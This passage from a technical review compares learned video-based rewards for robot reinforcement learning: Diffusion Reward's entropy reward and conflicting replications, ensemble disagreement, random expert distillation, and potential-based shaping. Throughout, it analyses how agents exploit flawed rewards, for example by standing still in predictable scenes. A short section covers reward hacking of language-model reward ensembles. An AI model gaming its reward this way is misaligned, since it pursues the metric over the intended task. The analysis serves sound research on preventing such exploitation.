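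**Strong priors.** The encoder that compresses the past frames can replace unfamiliar content with familiar content. Hansen and Wang describe a maze whose layout was not in the training data. The reconstruction put the agent and the goal in the right places, but took the walls from a maze in the training data. A video model that receives such codes is conditioned on a history that looks familiar, so its entropy may be low even though the codes describe the wrong scene.

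Their encoder's reconstructions had a signal-to-noise ratio of 38.3 decibels on tasks from the training data and 17.3 on new ones, so the squared error was more than 100 times as large on the new tasks. An off-the-shelf encoder trained on far more varied video scored about 36.5 on both. Diffusion Reward's encoder learns only from the expert videos, so a designer who keeps it should inspect its reconstructions of failures. A more broadly trained encoder would make this replacement less likely, though the video model's predictions about the new codes could still be wrong with high confidence.

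**Memorization.** The model for MetaWorld learned from only 5,039 frames, few enough for a large network to memorize. If a new history resembles one memorized video more than any other, the network may predict that video's next frame with near certainty, just as the model in the numerical example returned +1 for an input of 3. When Huang and colleagues extended the history to four or eight frames, performance fell slightly, which they suspect happened because the model overfitted to the expert trajectories.

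In **mode collapse**, a generative model leaves out possible outcomes. At the fork, a model that generates only one of the two good options has an entropy of 0 instead of 0.69. This hides the problem that the fork gets too little reward, but the model is confidently wrong whenever the expert takes the other option. The weapon example in *Vid2World* checked for mode collapse, and the variety of weapons was a good sign. So a model that has learned the data well can give a lower reward at a fork than one that has learned it badly.

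These causes may need different fixes, and more expert videos won't necessarily address any of them. Some video models include a separate uncertainty estimate. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) reports that its estimate can locate hallucinated parts of the picture when the input is out of distribution. Such an estimate provides information that the entropy of the predictions alone may not.

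### From familiar to useful

Even if low entropy always meant a familiar history, the agent might not be behaving like an expert, because Diffusion Reward's history is only two frames long. If the expert's first frames show little motion, an arm that rests in its starting pose for a hundred steps produces the same two frames as an expert about to begin.

Inferring that a familiar state is expert-like also depends on having trained the model only on expert videos. Huang and colleagues plan to use larger diffusion models trained on a wider range of data. Such a model should predict unusual scenes better, but its data would probably include ordinary failures too. A model trained on enough falling objects can predict quite well how a mug rolls off a table. Confident predictions therefore become weaker evidence of good behaviour as the training data gets broader.

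Expert moments also vary in how predictable and how useful they are. In two door-opening tasks, the entropy reward fell towards the end of the trajectory, as the task was nearing completion. Huang and colleagues think the door's motion may have been hard to model. An opening door also reveals what is behind it, and Arapin and colleagues expect uncertainty in that kind of region. The reward for ending the task can outweigh this drop, but the entropy reward on its own would favour the earlier, more predictable part of the trajectory.

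Römer and colleagues offer some evidence of how much a separate measure of familiarity can add. They used the entropy of a robot policy's proposed actions to predict whether a run would fail, in three simulated and two real tasks. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was 0.74 for entropy alone and 0.67 for an RND novelty score trained on the policy's successful runs. Raising an alarm only when both were high gave 0.78, partly because entropy can also be high in successful runs when the demonstrations vary.

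That rule still misses confident wrong predictions, because their entropy is low. An alarm that responds to either signal can catch them. In the paper's tests, it caught at least 93% of failures but also flagged more than half of the successful runs. Diffusion Reward also has an RND term, but that term rewards novelty instead of penalizing it, and measures novelty against the agent's own experience, not the expert videos.

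## Results with robots: the original experiments and later comparisons

The ways low entropy can mislead would matter little if agents trained with the entropy reward reliably learned their tasks. They did well in the original experiments. Teams with competing methods have since rerun Diffusion Reward, and in the largest rerun, agents did much worse with it than with no learned reward.

### Ten simulated tasks

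Huang and colleagues used seven MetaWorld tasks, in which a robot arm with a gripper performs actions such as closing a door, turning a dial or putting a nut on a peg. They also used three Adroit tasks, in which a robot hand opens a door, hammers in a nail or turns a pen. The hand is harder to control because each action consists of 18 to 28 numbers, instead of the arm's four. Each result is the average of five training runs.

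They compared Diffusion Reward with five alternatives:

- the sparse task reward alone
- the sparse reward plus an RND bonus
- AMP, the discriminator method that VIPER had also been up against
- VIPER
- a version of VIPER with its reward rescaled in the same way as Diffusion Reward's

Every method received the true task reward, and all used the same learning algorithm.

Diffusion Reward beat the best alternative by 38% on MetaWorld and 35% on Adroit. Huang and colleagues present the success rates as curves and don't specify whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. The gains are also for a fixed number of training steps, so they depend on both how fast a method learns and how well it does in the end.

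The sparse reward alone was enough for progress on easy tasks such as reaching a target or turning the dial, but not for opening the door or hammering with the hand. RND helped with moderately hard gripper tasks, such as pushing a coffee mug. AMP generally did better than RND on the simpler tasks but compared less well on harder ones. VIPER did worse than both. Huang and colleagues suspect that its log-likelihoods varied so much in size that the exploration bonus had little effect, and the rescaled version did do better. Diffusion Reward had its clearest lead on the hand's door and hammer tasks.

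The comparison with RND is the most informative, because the RND agent received Diffusion Reward without its entropy term. On nine of the ten tasks, the difference in their results shows what entropy adds to a true task reward and an exploration bonus. The exception is the Pen task, where Diffusion Reward used no RND bonus. No experiment trained an agent on entropy alone, so the study doesn't test whether entropy can be the only objective.

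### New tasks and real robots

Huang and colleagues also used their MetaWorld video model, without further training, to reward agents on five tasks absent from the expert videos. Diffusion Reward far outperformed the alternatives, with results averaged over four runs per task. On three more tasks, chosen at random, it outperformed VIPER in most cases. The agents also received the new task's sparse reward, which defined success, so the entropy reward only had to make the search more efficient, perhaps by favouring purposeful arm movements over random ones.

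A discriminator can transfer in a similar way. Huang and colleagues trained AMP's discriminator on closing a door, froze it, and used it to reward an agent for opening a drawer. The agent did fairly well, possibly because both tasks begin by reaching for an object, but an agent trained with Diffusion Reward did better.

Diffusion Reward includes two tests on real robots. In the first, a robot hand on an arm had to pick up a bowl. The entropy reward was higher for ten expert videos of the task than for ten random ones, but the model had been trained on those same expert videos. In the second, a robot arm had to press a button. A video model trained on 50 expert videos was used to add rewards to a fixed dataset, and a policy then learned offline from that dataset. Diffusion Reward had a significantly higher success rate than VIPER, and its policy could press a button in a position absent from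 the data.

Offline learning is fairly safe for a learned reward because the policy can't try an action, receive too high a reward and learn to repeat it. The learning algorithm, DrQ+BC, also encourages the policy to imitate the actions in the dataset. The button test therefore shows that the reward can help rank recorded behaviour, which is easier than staying reliable when a policy can find and exploit its errors.

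### Which parts of the reward matter

Huang and colleagues tested different versions of the reward on the hand's door and hammer tasks, with three runs per version. The entropy reward worked better than the likelihood reward with both the diffusion model and VideoGPT, and the diffusion model worked better than VideoGPT. They conclude that the choices of reward and model both contributed.

Randomness may explain part of entropy's advantage over likelihood. When Huang and colleagues removed the sampling noise from the entropy reward, success fell, and they note that the decline matched the results for the diffusion model's likelihood reward, which is also deterministic. Without noise, the sampler presumably picks the most probable code each time. The probability of the resulting frame should still be high for a narrow prediction and low for a spread-out one, so the reward should keep most of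 its information about familiarity. A fairer test would add random noise of the same size to the likelihood reward.

Huang and colleagues' experiment with several imagined frames suggests the same thing. Using two or three frames per step made little difference. With four, which gives the most accurate estimate of the entropy, learning stalled for a while before performance reached a satisfactory level. They think the lower variance led the agent to explore less. Too much sampling noise also hurt. If they are right about the cause, some of the benefit comes from noise that has nothing to do with expert behaviour, and a designer could get it more easily in other ways. Three runs per version are too few to settle this.

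The number of denoising steps mattered too. Of the values between 2 and 20 that they tried, about 10 worked best.

Success also depended on the balance between the entropy reward and the RND bonus, and was highest when their weights were 0.05 and 0.95 respectively. It fell significantly when Huang and colleagues removed the entropy term, and when they made it dominant. They attribute the drop under a dominant entropy term to agents getting stuck in local optima, where any small change in behaviour would reduce the reward. This could describe an agent that had found an easily predictable but useless situation, or one that had stopped exploring too early.

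Without the sparse reward, performance fell sharply, even though the agents still had both the entropy reward and the RND bonus. The fall was smaller on the door task, probably because an open door looks novel, so the RND bonus partly rewards success. Giving the sparse reward too little weight could also leave the agent without enough guidance. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend using the entropy reward alongside a true success signal, and their results are evidence against using it as a replacement.

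### Other tests without the task reward

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this further in *TeViR*, a paper about a competing method that generates a video of the whole task and rewards the agent for following it. They trained Diffusion Reward on eight MetaWorld tasks with the sparse reward and on eight without it, using three runs per task.

With the sparse reward and a budget of 1 million steps, Diffusion Reward helped with harder tasks such as opening a door or a drawer, though it learned slowly. It was compared with the sparse reward alone, without an RND bonus, so the improvement could have come from RND rather than from entropy.

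Without the sparse reward, both Diffusion Reward and VIPER failed on most of the tasks even after 2 million steps. On the door-closing task, the policy trained with Diffusion Reward learned the right behaviour and then lost it. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the entropy reward is unstable on its own. The collapse would be expected if the agent had found something more rewarding than closing the door. But they plot only the success rate, so the learned reward may have fallen too. They also seem to have kept the RND bonus. If its weight was still 0.95, even these agents were mostly exploring, at least early in training.

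Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar ranking in *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL*. Their method also rewards an agent for following a generated video. After 500,000 steps, it was ahead of Diffusion Reward and VIPER on 11 of 12 MetaWorld tasks. All the methods learned the remaining task, closing a drawer. This adds less evidence than it might seem to, because three of the researchers also worked on *TeViR* and it is unclear whether the Diffusion Reward agents received a sparse reward. The paper calls the tasks reward-free, but its appendix describes Diffusion Reward as using the sparse reward.

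### Worse than no learned reward

The strongest evidence against Diffusion Reward comes from *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Li and colleagues who wrote *MURAL*. Their method, DiTaR, rewards changes in how well recent frames fit a model of the task. For comparison, they retrained VIPER, Diffusion Reward and ReWiND, a method that estimates progress from video and a written instruction. The tests covered 12 MetaWorld tasks and four from ManiSkill, another set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

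All agents received the sparse reward and an RND bonus. The table shows the average success rate at the end of training and the share of tasks on which that rate was at least 80%.

| Learned reward | MetaWorld success | MetaWorld tasks at 80% or more | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill tasks at 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 50.0% | 74.6% | 50.0% |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 33.3% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
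| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 8.3% | 30.8% | 0% |
| ReWiND | 65.2% | 33.3% | 55.0% | 0% |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 91.7% | 87.5% | 100% |

Adding Diffusion Reward lowered the average success rate by about 44 percentage points on both benchmarks. Only one of the 12 MetaWorld tasks ended at 80% or more, so the other 11 must have averaged between 5% and 7%. VIPER also did worse than using no learned reward, but by less.

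This directly contradicts the original study. Both teams compared agents that had the sparse reward and RND with agents that also had the entropy reward. Adding the entropy reward led to a large improvement in Huang and colleagues' experiments and a large decline in Li and colleagues' experiments.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

Li and colleagues had more reason to get the most out of their own method than out of its rivals. So did Huang and colleagues, whose version of VIPER did worse than RND alone, even though VIPER had come close to the true reward on two benchmarks in its own paper. Each method looks best in the paper that introduced it, probably in part because a team that can't beat the older methods is less likely to publish.

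DiTaR also learned from much broader data. About 95% of its training videos came from large collections of real robot recordings, while Diffusion Reward learned only from expert videos of the test tasks. This difference in data affects the comparison between the two methods, but not the one between Diffusion Reward and no learned reward.

The reward weights can explain only a small part of the decline. Li and colleagues used the same weights for every learned reward on a given task. On ten of the 12 MetaWorld tasks, they used the original study's weights of 0.05 for the learned reward and 0.95 for RND. The learned reward had a weight of 0.5 for turning a dial and 0.95 for closing a drawer. Even if these larger weights had reduced Diffusion Reward's success from 100% to 0% on both tasks, correcting them would raise its average only to 29.8%.

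The time between frames is a more plausible cause. In the original MetaWorld experiments, the simulator repeated each action three times before the agent saw a new frame. Li and colleagues didn't repeat actions, so consecutive frames show less movement and copying the last frame becomes a better prediction. Closely spaced frames had already led VIPER's policies to stand still on RLBench, and the entropy reward may have the same weakness.

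Smaller steps also shift the balance from the task reward toward the learned reward. Suppose a success is 240 simulator steps away and gives a single reward of 1. If the simulator repeats each action three times, the success is 80 decisions away, and a discount factor of 0.99 reduces its value to 0.45. Without repetition, it is 240 decisions away and its value falls to 0.09. Suppose the agent could instead stay somewhere slightly more predictable than the expert videos, with an entropy score of 1 and a weight of 0.05. Over the same stretch of time, it would collect a discounted total of 2.8 with repetition, about 6 times the value of the success, and 4.6 without repetition, about 50 times the value.

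This explanation is a guess, but a single run with the original spacing could test it. If it is right, Diffusion Reward can work better than the table suggests, but it is more fragile than the original study suggests, because changing a routine setting would be enough to turn a large gain into a large loss.

The tasks also differed, since only two of the 12 MetaWorld tasks, pushing a coffee mug and turning a dial, were among the original seven. Li and colleagues list their training settings in detail, but they don't report the number of runs per task or give error bars for the averages. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 44 points on both benchmarks.

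They also tested offline learning on a real robot arm, using 150 demonstrations of three tasks, such as putting an object in a basket. They labelled the same recordings with each method's rewards, trained a policy on each labelled set and gave it ten trials per task. Policies succeeded in 16.7% of trials with VIPER, 26.7% with Diffusion Reward, 43.3% with ReWiND and 83.3% with DiTaR. Diffusion Reward beat VIPER, as in the original button test, but by only 8 successes to 5 in 30 trials each, which could easily be chance. The test didn't include a policy trained without a learned reward, so it can't show whether VIPER or Diffusion Reward helped.

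### Mixed results with other rewards and algorithms

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) also retrained Diffusion Reward for their paper *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, GenReward, generates a video of the task and rewards the agent for behavior that resembles it. It also rewards actions likely to lead to a goal image taken from that video.

The table shows results for agents trained with DrQ-v2. Walker Walk and Hopper Stand are simulated movement tasks with distracting backgrounds, and their figures are total rewards out of about 1,000. The other two rows give success rates. The environment's reward was sparse in Reach and frequent in the other three tasks.

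| Task | Environment reward only | With Diffusion Reward | With GenReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 640 ± 74 | 28 ± 2 | 782 ± 110 |
| Hopper Stand | 646 ± 161 | 776 ± 58 | 821 ± 96 |
| Adroit Door | 60% ± 20 | 0% ± 0 | 90% ± 10 |
| MetaWorld Reach | 25% ± 5 | 60% ± 10 | 85% ± 5 |

Diffusion Reward helped on two tasks and badly hurt performance on the other two. The results on the movement tasks are consistent with the idea that the entropy reward favours stillness, because a standing hopper is easier to predict than a walker in motion. But with only one standing task and one walking task, this could be a coincidence.

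The door result is hard to reconcile with the original study, where Diffusion Reward had one of its clearest leads at opening the door with the robot hand, using only a sparse environment reward. In this comparison it never succeeded, despite frequent feedback from the environment. A setup error, or an entropy reward too large relative to the environment's reward, seems at least as likely an explanation as a flaw in the basic idea.

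In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and trains the agent inside it. GenReward raised the total reward on several difficult MetaWorld tasks. When the task was to move a puck between bins, for example, the total rose from 398 to 822. The agent trained with Diffusion Reward picked up the puck but carried it away from the target.

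### Repeated frames, shuffled frames and moved cameras

Li and colleagues also tested the rewards without training policies, by altering expert videos and recomputing the rewards. Some changes disrupted the order of events, which should lower the reward. Others altered the camera or the lighting but not the behaviour, so the reward should stay the same.

| Change to the video | Diffusion Reward, MetaWorld | VIPER, MetaWorld | Diffusion Reward, real robot | VIPER, real robot |
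|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring frames shuffled | −0.6% | −10.2% | +0.1% | −10.0% |
| Frames moved by up to two places | −0.3% | −4.7% | −0.2% | −5.5% |
| Longer segments shuffled | +0.5% | −9.3% | −1.6% | −11.8% |
| Camera shifted | 42.8% | 44.6% | 32.3% | 10.2% |
| Camera turned by 8 degrees | 44.7% | 40.9% | 34.7% | 16.1% |
| Strong change in lighting | 39.3% | 49.7% | 21.0% | 29.5% |

The last three rows give only the size of the change, not its direction. Percentages also depend on where a reward's zero is set. A fall from −10 to −14 is a change of 40%, but after adding 100 to every reward, the same fall is about 4%. Comparisons between the two methods are therefore less reliable than comparisons within one column.

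In the first column, shifting the camera changed Diffusion Reward about 70 times as much as shuffling neighbouring frames did. VIPER is more sensitive to frame order, which makes sense because only a likelihood reward compares each new frame with the prediction. The entropy reward can fall only if the shuffled frames make the model's next prediction more spread out. They hardly did, although no expert produces frames in that order, and this is further evidence that entropy need not rise for unfamiliar histories.

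Of all the video changes Li and colleagues tested, duplicating frames is the one a policy could most easily produce itself, because a robot can repeat its camera's frames by standing still but can't shuffle them. In 16 expert videos from a real robot, duplicating frames raised Diffusion Reward by 6.8% and VIPER by 5.3%, and looping a segment raised Diffusion Reward by 7.4%. In 16 videos from Bridge, a public collection of robot recordings, duplicating frames raised Diffusion Reward by only 0.9% but VIPER by 7.0%.

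In one MetaWorld video of a button press, zooming in by 25% raised the Diffusion Reward by 33.5% on average and sharply lowered the VIPER reward. The zoomed images were presumably unlike the training data, so a reward for familiarity should have fallen. With a camera on the wrist, a policy can produce much the same effect by moving the arm closer to an object, though it can't change the zoom of a fixed camera.

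### Misleading rewards and exploited rewards

These tests show that the entropy reward can be misleading, but not that a policy exploited it. A low success rate alone doesn't establish exploitation, because it can have other causes.

An agent might find that holding still earns a high entropy score and stop trying to open the drawer. Its learned reward would rise while its success stayed at zero, which is exploitation. An agent might also retreat to its starting pose because unfamiliar positions have strongly negative scores, which is exploitation even though the agent only avoids penalties. But if the rewards are too noisy to learn from, or a coding error assigns them to the wrong frames, the policy may never improve its score. Success would be just as low, but the policy would not have exploited the reward.

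The total reward in Diffusion Reward also includes the shrinking RND bonus, so the total could fall even while the entropy reward rises. A plot meant to detect exploitation has to show the entropy reward separately.

None of the comparisons includes such a plot for Diffusion Reward. The policy that lost the ability to close a door in *TeViR* and the one that carried the puck away look most like exploitation of the reward, but the published evidence for both is limited to success rates, total rewards from the environment and pictures of the behaviour. Li and colleagues plot how the learned reward changed during training, but only for DiTaR. It rose overall on all 12 MetaWorld tasks, and the policies succeeded on most of them. The same plot for Diffusion Reward, on the 11 tasks where it mostly failed, would show whether those agents had learned to exploit the entropy reward or had learned nothing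 from it.

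## Two alternatives: disagreement between models, and scoring change instead of confidence

Entropy has two weaknesses as a reward. A confident wrong prediction has the same entropy as a confident right one, and a motionless scene is easy to predict, so an agent can earn reward by waiting. Ensembles, groups of models trained for the same purpose, address the false confidence because their predictions often differ when they have to extrapolate. Other methods discourage waiting by rewarding what the agent changes instead of the situation it is in.

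### Two sources of spread

Suppose K models each predict the next frame. Let p_k be the prediction of model k, and p̄ the average of all K predictions. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(p_k) + average of KL(p_k‖p̄).

The identity follows from replacing ln p̄ with ln p_k − ln(p_k/p̄) in the formula for the entropy. The average entropy of the models' predictions estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when every model predicts the true probabilities. The average divergence is the ensemble disagreement. It is zero only when all the models make the same prediction, and it estimates the epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce.

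| Predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, both 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two models, each certain of a different outcome | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Four models, each 97% sure of a different frame | 1.39 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Four models, all 97% sure of the same frame | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

The two pairs of models have the same total entropy for different reasons. The models that both assign 50% to each outcome may be correctly describing a fair coin, but when two models each assign 100% to a different outcome, at least one of them is extrapolating badly.

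A reward that penalizes only disagreement avoids two of the errors caused by penalizing entropy. At a fork with two good options, every well-trained model in the ensemble predicts both, so the disagreement is zero and the agent isn't penalized. In an unfamiliar situation where each of four models confidently predicts a different frame, each model's entropy is only 0.17, so no single model can provide a warning, but the disagreement among them is 1.22.

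As the last row of the table shows, if all four models confidently predict the same wrong frame, their disagreement is zero. This could easily happen in a motionless scene, where every model may copy the last frame, so disagreement doesn't remove the reward for standing still.

Disagreement among K models also can't exceed ln K, which is 1.61 for five models. Disagreement over whole video frames can reach this limit quickly, since small differences on each of 64 codes add up to a large difference between predicted frames. Computing the disagreement for each code separately and adding the results would give a more graded signal.

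### Rewards from ensembles of predictors

When models predict a number instead of a distribution, as many do, the variance of the members' predictions serves as the measure of disagreement. Suppose a gripper will end up at −1 or +1 with equal probability. Two networks trained to minimize squared error will both predict the mean, 0, so the variance between them is 0. If one network instead predicts −1 and the other +1, the variance is 1.

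Zhang and Liu (2021), in *Sample Efficient Imitation Learning via Reward Function Trained in Advance*, built a reward from this variance. Their method, MRFIL, trains five networks on expert demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. The networks differ only in their random starting weights. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the variance of the five predictions is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. The inequality in their printed formula is reversed, which would reward the agent for leaving the data, but their text makes the intended direction clear.

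A reward of 1 for everything familiar doesn't indicate which familiar action leads to the goal. Zhang and Liu add a term that pulls the policy towards the expert's actions, and they argue that without it the learned reward would have to be very precise. They also train the policy inside a learned model of the environment before it acts in the real one. In simulated movement tasks, MRFIL did better than two adversarial imitation methods on three of the tasks they discuss, and somewhat worse than one of those methods on a fourth. The experiments used over 10,000 expert episodes for training and didn't compare MRFIL with a policy that only copies the expert, so we can't tell from them how much the variance reward contributed.

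Disagreement-regularized imitation learning (DRIL) measures how much policies disagree about what to do, rather than how much models disagree about what will happen. It trains several policies by behaviour cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action from the state. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the reward as +1 when the variance among these policies is at most a high quantile of the variance on the expert data, and −1 otherwise. The paper's implementation replaces the ensemble with a single network and randomly switches off some of its units to get varied predictions, which takes less compute.

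Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, tested DRIL on CarRacing, a simulated driving task with camera-like images and continuous controls. Each of five policies learned from a random resample of the demonstrations. A step got a reward of −1 if the policies disagreed on it more than the 98th percentile of their disagreement on the expert data, so about 2% of the expert's steps would get −1. Training alternated between updates on this reward and updates that copy the expert.

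With a single demonstration, DRIL's average score was 61% higher than the best behaviour cloning result for one kind of expert and 112% higher for another. With 20 demonstrations the advantage narrowed, and for one expert the best cloned policy scored about 7% above the best DRIL policy. These DRIL policies were saved when their true task score peaked during training. A designer who uses a learned reward because there is no true score couldn't select policies this way.

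The reward often carried little information. Petrazzini and Antonelo compared two kinds of policy. When the policy drew its actions from a Beta distribution, which is bounded, disagreement usually stayed below the threshold, so the agent received +1 almost everywhere.

Their formula also has a loophole. It computes the uncertainty as aᵀΣa, where a is the agent's action (steering, and throttle or brake) and Σ is the covariance of the five policies' suggested actions. If the agent leaves all the controls at zero, then a = 0 and the uncertainty is 0, however much the five policies disagree. A stationary car would therefore collect +1 at every frame until the 1,000-frame limit, while a car that completes the lap would end the episode earlier and collect less. The updates that copy the expert discourage staying parked, but the reward itself encourages it. Dividing a by its length would remove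 the dependence on the action's size, though the formula would then need a rule for a = 0.

### Random network distillation as a familiarity reward

An ensemble isn't the only way to measure what a model has not seen. RND does it with a single network's error in reproducing the output of a fixed random one. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, turned this into a reward for familiarity. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who developed GenReward.) They train the network only on the expert's states and actions, freeze it, and give the agent

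r = exp(−σL),

where L is the squared error and σ sets how fast the reward falls. They choose σ so that most expert examples get a reward close to 1. With σ = 10, for example, an error of 0.01 gives 0.90 and an error of 0.5 gives 0.007.

When used as an exploration bonus, RND rewards the agent for large prediction errors from a model trained on the agent's own experience. Random expert distillation instead rewards small errors from a model trained on the expert's experience, which is much closer to what a designer worried about out-of-distribution states wants. The reward also depends on actions, so an agent that rests where an expert would have moved can get a low reward even in a familiar state. A version trained on videos without actions would lose this advantage.

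The method is meant to estimate the support of the expert's behaviour, which is the set of states and actions the expert might produce, regardless of how often. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the support includes both heads and tails. Both get the same reward, so an agent gains nothing by choosing heads every time. But Wang and colleagues note that if the expert behaves randomly enough, the support may include every action in every state, and with unlimited data the reward would be the same everywhere.

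A small error doesn't prove that a state is familiar. Wang and colleagues show that the error can be zero outside the support of the data, because the random network may happen not to vary in the direction that separates the new state from the data. Using several random networks makes this less likely. The error would also be zero everywhere if the trained network matched the random one exactly, but Wang and colleagues report that standard training didn't produce an exact match in their experiments.

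*Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that the method works well with enough expert data but poorly when the data are sparse. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) reports that it can also perform poorly when the policy starts far from the expert, or when its inputs are the large internal representations of a learned world model. The formula helps explain the problem with distant starts. With σ = 10, reducing the error from 2 to 1 raises the reward from 0.000000002 to 0.00005, which gives the policy almost no guidance. The 2025 paper's remedy also estimates which states the current policy visits, which encourages exploration early in training.

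### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models for text and images can also form an ensemble. Suppose three of them give an ordinary answer scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and an odd one 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. Both answers average 0.7, but their lowest scores are 0.7 and 0.2, so training a policy on the lowest score favors the ordinary answer. Coste and colleagues studied conservative rules like this for language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) and found that they reduced exploitation.

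In the same year, Eisenstein and colleagues raised the main objection in *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. Members of an ensemble can make the same mistakes, which the policy then exploits. Ensembles were more robust when their members started from separately pretrained language models than when they shared a pretrained model and differed only in later training.

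Errors that all members share limit how much averaging helps. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared by all members and half independent. Averaging five members reduces the independent half to 0.1, for a total variance of 0.6. In the earlier example of choosing the best-scoring of 1,000 equally good options, the overestimate falls from 3.24 to 2.51. Adding more members can't bring it below 2.29 because the shared error remains, and disagreement between members doesn't measure that error.

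Comparing reward models that measure different things makes shared errors less likely. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for text-to-image generators. The target reward might be the accuracy of text drawn in the image. Training on that reward alone produces images with legible text but also noise and blurred backgrounds. The usual remedy penalizes the generator for moving away from its original version, but this slows learning because the penalty also applies to good images.

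GARDO applies the penalty only to the images whose reward looks least trustworthy, about 10% of each batch. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image beats on the main reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 30% and 20% on the other two gets a score of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, and probably a penalty. If the other two models rate an image more highly than the main reward does, it gets a negative score and no penalty. This is more targeted than ordinary ensemble disagreement, because only rewards that are too high can be exploited.

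The method also regularly replaces the original version used for the penalty with a recent one, and it increases the training signal for good images that differ from others generated for the same prompt. Diversity is desirable here because it concerns what the generator produces, not how unsure a video model is, as in the conditional-entropy reward.

The table shows results after 600 steps of training on text accuracy. HPSv3 is a separate model of human preferences that was not used in training.

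| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Penalty on all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO matches the text accuracy of training without a penalty and keeps the original image quality. In a second task, which tests whether the image contains the requested objects in the right number and arrangement, GARDO again matched the unpenalized generator's accuracy, at 0.95, but its HPSv3 score fell to 9.27. Penalizing all images kept HPSv3 at 10.17, though accuracy reached only 0.81. He and colleagues also report image scores from the two auxiliary reward models, but these are weaker evidence because GARDO uses the same models to select which images to penalize.

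The approach needs existing reward models for the same kind of output. He et al. call this its main limitation and leave open whether the approach would scale to video generators. A robot designer might use an ensemble's disagreement to decide where to distrust a learned reward, but would have to test whether disagreement is high in the states that the policy exploits.

### Paying for change

An ensemble may detect unfamiliar states, but an agent can still earn reward by waiting in familiar ones. DiTaR addresses this by using a difference between two scores. Its results on MetaWorld and ManiSkill were far better than those of Diffusion Reward.

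DiTaR first has to score a video clip. Li and colleagues train two smaller encoders on top of a pretrained video encoder. The first helps a decoder reconstruct later frames from earlier ones. The decoder also receives a written instruction for the task, so it gains little if the first encoder stores what the instruction already contains. Li and colleagues then freeze the first encoder and the decoder, remove the instruction, and train the second encoder to supply the missing information. DiTaR treats the second encoder's output as the part of the video relevant to the task.

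Another network receives a noisy version of this output, along with the preceding frames and the instruction, and predicts the clean version. If its mean squared error at time t is e_t, the compatibility score and the reward are

φ_t = exp(−e_t) and r_t = φ_t − φ_{t−4}.

An error of 0.1 gives a score of 0.90 and an error of 0.7 gives 0.50. φ depends on the observed frames, as a likelihood reward does and an entropy reward does not.

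Suppose an agent waits for 100 steps in a situation where φ is 0.9. If the reward were φ itself, the agent would earn 90. Under DiTaR it earns nothing, because the difference between two equal scores is 0. If the gap between the two times were one step, the rewards over a run would add up to the final score minus the initial one, because the scores in between cancel. With a gap of four steps, they add up to the sum of the last four scores minus the sum of the first four. An agent whose score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and stays there earns about 1.6, whether this takes 20 steps or 200.

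The same cancellation limits the damage from false confidence. Moving from a state with a spread-out prediction to one with a confident wrong prediction raised the entropy reward by 1.22 per step, or 122 in total if the agent stayed there indefinitely. If the reward were the one-step change in negative entropy, the agent would receive the 1.22 only once and would lose it on leaving.

The reward has to count decreases in φ as well as increases. If a robot moves its hand in front of the camera and φ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the robot loses as much reward as it gains when it takes the hand away. Replacing negative rewards with zero would reward the robot for repeating this forever.

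### What shaping guarantees

Rewards of this kind have a long history under the name of potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the central result in 1999. Let Φ(s) be any function of the state, called the potential, and let γ be the discount factor. For each move from state s to state s′, the agent receives the true reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discounted sum of these extra terms over an endless run is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, because each +γΦ(s′) cancels the −Φ(s′) of the next step after discounting. The policy can't influence −Φ(s₀), so the extra terms change every policy's total by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. In runs that end, this holds only if the potential is set to zero at the end. Otherwise the policy could gain by finishing in a state with a high potential.

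The guarantee holds even if Φ is badly wrong. A wrong potential may slow learning by leading the agent in unhelpful directions, but it can't make a useless policy optimal. For the same reason, shaping can't define a task. Without a true reward, every policy with the same starting state earns the same total reward, so there is nothing to learn. A designer who uses shaping still needs a way to detect success.

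DiTaR's reward only approximates the exact form. It doesn't multiply the later score by γ, and it uses a gap of four steps. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, the discounted sum of φ_t − φ_{t−4} is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%, of the discounted sum of φ, apart from terms for the first few steps. An agent can therefore still gain by staying where φ is high, but only about 1/25 as much as if φ itself were the reward.

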